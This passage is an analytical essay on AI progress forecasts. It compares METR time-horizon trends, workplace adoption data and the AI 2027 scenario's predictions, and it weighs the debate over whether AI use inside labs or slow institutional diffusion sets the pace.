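OpenAI makes the GPT models and o3, and Anthropic makes the Claude models. The figures up to Opus 4.5 are from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the Opus 4.6 figure is from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, and the last is from Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026). METR changed its tasks during this period, so the comparison is rough.

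### Progress against the extrapolations

Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. They calculated that if this continued, AI would be able to do many month-long software tasks within five years. At that rate, the best models would have gone from just under two hours in spring 2025 to about ten hours by September 2026. They reached about 40 hours, a level not expected until late 2027 on the old trend. The capability came about 14 months early on a 31-month forecast, which is outside the 30% margin.

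Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, took the recent speed-up into account and was still too cautious. In January 2026, her median guess for the best horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, with a likely range of 15 to 40 hours. Less than two months later, Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). By September, the best models were at the top of her range.

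Some forecasters expected faster progress than occurred. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) wrote that he had seen reasonably compelling arguments for an eight-hour time horizon by August 2025, because companies were spending much more on training. GPT-5, released that month, had a horizon of less than four hours. Early in 2026, *METR Time Horizons* predicted that growth, by then about tenfold a year, would slow in 2026 or 2027. In November 2026 the horizon was still growing about tenfold a year, doubling every 3.6 months.

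The individual measurements are much less certain than the trend. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because few of METR's tasks were long enough to challenge it. METR had timed people on only five of its 31 longest tasks and estimated the times for the rest. On tasks longer than eight hours, reviewers rejected at least 16% of the runs that automatic scoring had passed, according to Metavert.

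In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis allowing for errors in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. A consistent error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, but at the current rate that is about four months of progress, so it would move a forecast date only slightly.

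However, equal steps on the chart may not be equally hard. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks lasting from 2 to 30 minutes are nearly equally difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Part of the rapid rise after GPT-4 came from progress through this 2-to-30-minute range.

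### Work that a computer can't check

The time horizon covers tasks with a clear right answer, and companies can train models on such tasks by rewarding correct results. Most jobs also include work that nobody can score automatically.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) updated METR's measurements and added some tasks of this kind. In one, models designed new tests of AI for METR's staff to use. The staff judged none useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Their test designs are improving, since METR rated the best recent ones "borderline above the bar" and those from a year earlier "clearly below the bar". But METR has too few such tasks to fit a trend, so forecasters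 cannot extrapolate one to predict when models will have good judgement.

Companies have also begun to publish results from real work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks that staff do at the research group Epoch AI. None of them, including the two strongest public models, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) reports how well the company's AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, did work assigned by its researchers. In October 2026, the agents completed an estimated 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Their success rate was 79% at monitoring training runs but 25% at writing the code that serves models to users.

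*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the writer and investor Ramez Naam (2026), uses these data and similar data from Google to estimate 80% horizons for real work of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The horizons Naam estimated from METR's chart for the same models were 33 and 41 times longer. According to Faisal, the gap had roughly tripled since June.

Critics have objected that some of the tasks may be impossible, and that Anthropic, which has published less, may be far ahead. The data also lack a human comparison. METR's tasks have known solutions, but a researcher may ask an agent to fix a fault that no colleague could fix from the same short message. The 16-minute estimate therefore probably understates what the agents can do somewhat, though hardly by a factor of 33.

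Success also depends less on task length in real work than on METR's tasks. A 46% success rate on tasks of about three hours implies a 50% horizon of a little over two hours. That is roughly ten times OpenAI's 80% horizon, whereas on METR's tasks the 50% horizon is four times the 80% horizon. Many short real tasks must therefore fail for reasons other than length, such as missing background or vague instructions. Longer horizons alone may not remove those failures.

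### A billion users and a quarter of firms

Consumers adopted generative AI extremely fast. ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users in 2023, and OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* reports 1.2 billion weekly users in all in September 2026. People could use it on phones and computers they already owned, mostly for free. Investors covered the losses, as Google once did for YouTube.

Firms have adopted AI more slowly. A quarter of American businesses use it, according to Census Bureau figures that Fortune reported in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026), although the share is above 60% among computing and publishing firms. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026) found that 53% of American employees use AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% use it daily. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* reports that 37% of companies see any effect on operating profit,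 a share that has not grown.

These figures are compatible because they are based on different definitions of adoption. The adoption date has passed if it is the year in which half of employees have tried AI at work, but it may be a long way off if it is the year in which half use it every day.

Using AI also does not necessarily mean producing more with it. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) describes a study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang in which AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180%, but software releases rose by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match.

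Most of the gain can disappear if AI speeds up coding but everything else takes as long as before. If coding takes a share *s* of the work behind a release and becomes 2.8 times as fast, a release takes 1 − *s* + *s*/2.8 of the old time. Releases rise by 30% if that equals 1/1.3, which makes *s* about 36%. With that share, releases would rise by only 56% even if AI did all the coding instantly, because people would still have to decide what to build, review it and test it. The real causes are surely messier, since 180% was the largest increase and programmers may now write more code for each release.

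Management can speed up adoption. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. Code changes per developer doubled, and the share later undone did not rise. This is good evidence that a determined firm can change quickly, but code changes, like coding activity, are only a step toward the product that customers see.

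### Ninety per cent of code

In March 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the Council on Foreign Relations that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months, and perhaps essentially all of it within a year. He added that programmers would still have to specify what the code should do.

Amodei's forecast was wrong about code in general. A few weeks after he made it, Google, which was not a slow adopter, put AI's share of its own new code at somewhat over 30%. In October 2025 Amodei said that the 90% figure was true inside Anthropic and at some companies it worked with. For those companies the forecast came true no more than about a month late. AI now writes most of the code at the leading laboratories, so his timing was accurate for the firms he knew best, though much too early for everyone else.

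Even if the forecast had come true everywhere on time, that would have been weak evidence of higher productivity. In METR's randomised trial of early-2025 coding tools, open-source developers took longer to finish tasks when they were allowed to use AI. A firm can have AI write most of its code and be no more productive if people spend the time they save checking it.

### *AI 2027*

The most detailed forecast with specific dates is *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group. The group's leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, used to work at OpenAI and had written a similar year-by-year forecast in 2021. In the scenario, a leading company uses AI to speed up its own research, automates coding early in 2027 and reaches superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, by the end of that year. The forecasters said they were highly uncertain.

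Early in 2026 they graded their predictions for 2025 in the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026):

| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| A leading company valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | OpenAI, by October 2025 |
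| Length of coding task done with 80% success | The trajectory in their model | Growing at 1.04 times the forecast pace |
| AI's speed-up of AI research | A modest gain | Behind the forecast |

The task-length grade depends on which forecast is used. Progress ran at 0.66 times the pace forecast in the graph published with the scenario, but that graph contained an error. Overall, the group estimated that progress ran at about 65% of the scenario's pace. Its later review, *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), raised the estimate to 70–90%.

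If events move at a fraction *m* of the forecast pace, they take 1/*m* times as long as forecast, so a forecast meets the 30% rule only if *m* is at least 1/1.3, or 77%. The scenario's events for the start of 2027 were 21 months away when the group published it. At 65% of the forecast pace, they would take 32 months and come at the end of 2027, too late to meet the rule. At 80%, they would take 26 months and meet it. The later range of grades includes values on both sides of 77%.

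Two of the milestones for the end of 2026 can already be compared with measurements, with opposite results. In a central version of the group's model, the 80% horizon reaches about three work weeks, or 120 hours, by then. If the best models have a 50% horizon of 40 hours and an 80% horizon a quarter as long, their 80% horizon is about ten hours, a twelfth of the milestone. At the current doubling time, they would take about a year to reach 120 hours.

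The other milestone was for AI to speed up progress in AI software by a factor of 1.9. METR estimates that Anthropic's models are now improving about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, puts this several months ahead of the scenario. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) The comparison is loose, since METR's figure covers one company and includes causes other than AI. Still, the scenario seems to have predicted the speedup correctly but misjudged how capable the models would have to be to produce it.

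Other forecasters underestimated how soon customers would pay for AI, even though they slightly overestimated its progress on the coding test. This runs against the pattern of the older cases. In the survey that Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* examines, respondents expected a score of 88% on the test by the end of 2025, and the actual score was 81%. They underestimated the combined revenue of the leading AI companies by about half. However, *Situational awareness a two year scorecard*, which grades a 2024 essay by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, found that revenue was well behind the roughly $100 billion a year he had sketched for 2026.

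### Whether adoption takes decades

In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI will change the economy only as fast as people adopt it, as happened with electricity. They distinguish between new methods, the products firms build with them, and the spread of those products through society. Each stage has its own pace. In his slides, Narayanan uses language models as an example of the first stage and an AI code editor as an example of the second. For the third, he describes people first creating simple apps and later adapting their habits to software made for one person.

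Narayanan and Kapoor argue that institutions, organisations and regulators limit how quickly AI is adopted, so its use in consequential or safety-critical work lags its capability by decades. They add that benchmark scores measure progress in methods and are a poor guide to whether a product is useful. The tests of real work support their point about benchmarks, because the models with the highest scores still fall short of an ordinary employee.

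Software, unlike a factory motor, reaches users immediately, but this removes only one part of the diffusion lag. OpenAI can give a better model to a billion people in a day without anyone replacing a machine, which explains ChatGPT's growth. Microsoft's speech recognition also reached customers immediately, but most of them ignored it.

A more interesting reply is that AI can do much of the work of its own adoption. Factory owners waited decades to electrify, partly because few engineers knew how to lay out an electric factory. AI can already write the programs that connect old systems, draft new procedures and train staff. If it does these things well, the lag should shrink as capability rises, which was not possible with earlier technologies. However, installation depends heavily on judgement and on knowledge of the particular firm, where models are weakest. AI also can't accept liability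 or grant permission, and delays over both have been important in radiology.

Critics of Narayanan and Kapoor can also accept a slow start. *AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that they argue from gradual effects to continuity with past technologies, and from that continuity to AI being normal. It suggests that the effects may be gradual only at first. It also concedes that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right about whether the labour market will be unrecognisable in 2035. The two sides therefore disagree less about the timing of ordinary job losses than their titles suggest.

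### Research inside the laboratories

The most important reply for forecasts like *AI 2027* is that AI companies can use AI in their own research without waiting for the public to adopt it. They make the tool, employ its users and need no one's permission. If AI speeds up research, the next model comes sooner and speeds up research again.

Adoption inside AI labs has been quick. According to OpenAI's November report, its median researcher uses $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, or more than half a million dollars over a working year. No survey of ordinary firms shows use close to that level.

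Progress seems to have sped up since then. METR had access to Anthropic's internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Mowshowitz's summary, METR's central estimate is that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributes most of the speedup to AI and saw no bottleneck that would stop the speedup from growing. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning.

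dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that it also fits well with a less dramatic pattern, in which progress jumped once when Anthropic introduced Mythos, a larger family of models, and then continued 1.63 times as fast as before. METR argues against a jump alone, but a jump with a smaller acceleration is harder to rule out from the few points METR could publish.

Forecasts of AI progress depend heavily on whether the acceleration compounds. If progress stays at twice the old speed, ten years' worth of progress at the old rate takes five years. If the speed instead doubles again after each further year's worth of progress, the first year's worth takes six months, the second three months and the third six weeks, and the total never exceeds one year. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) reaches a similar result by naive extrapolation,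 with superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. A single measured doubling of speed is consistent with both a constant faster speed and compounding acceleration.

Anthropic defines "dramatically accelerated progress" as at least twice the fastest pace it had sustained before AI contributed much. Cotra thinks the company has already reached that threshold. Anthropic declared the threshold met a few days later, but in its amended share-sale filing (November 2026) it based this on what it expects from future models rather than on what it has observed.

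METR (2026) found Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step forward on tasks with checkable answers, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research. OpenAI's agents fail at more than half of their tasks that take two to four hours. Agents can greatly speed up a laboratory while people still choose the research directions and fix the failures. To extrapolate to research without people, forecasters would need a trend in the agents' judgement, which METR can't yet measure.

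The reply is therefore a good answer to the claim that AI research must wait for public adoption, but it is much weaker support for forecasts of early adoption by everybody else. Suppose that, at the old pace of research, AI would be able to do some job in four years, and that firms would then take ten years to adopt it. Doubling the pace of research would bring wide use from 14 years away to 12. To bring it much closer, AI would have to shorten the ten years as well.

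### Precedents and tests

Three cases support Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that people will adopt AI more slowly than it improves. Hospitals hired more radiologists as radiology software improved, factories were slow to electrify, and self-driving cars are still spreading city by city.

Their critics can cite solar power, which grew faster than official forecasts predicted, as well as touchscreen phones and the quick switch by professional film editors. Online video supports both sides. The other products and services it depended on took years to arrive, but it then spread very quickly, so slow adoption in a technology's first decade is weak evidence about its second.

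Further records on benchmarks will not settle the dispute, because both sides expect them. The arguments do lead to different expectations about other measures:

| Measure | Late 2026 | If institutions set the pace | If AI speeds up its own adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees using AI daily | 16% | Climbs a few points a year | Passes half within a few years |
| Companies reporting any effect on profit | 37% | Stays nearly flat, then rises as firms reorganise | Rises soon after models improve |
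| Gain in software releases | 30% | Stays far below the gain in coding | Catches up with the gain in coding |
| Time from a capable product to wide use | Years | Much the same for each new generation of models | Shorter for each new generation |

Neither side has published these entries as dated forecasts; they are only what each side's arguments imply. The pace inside the laboratories should be tested separately from adoption. If that pace is still about twice the old rate at the end of 2027, the compounding forecasts will have failed, regardless of adoption. If it has doubled again, those forecasts will look much stronger, even if adoption is still rising by only a few points a year.

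Better headsets did not bring virtual reality a mass market, which is a reason for caution on both sides. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found more software but no matching rise in downloads. If that continues, demand for what AI makes will be the limit in some markets, and neither faster research nor faster adoption would remove that limit.
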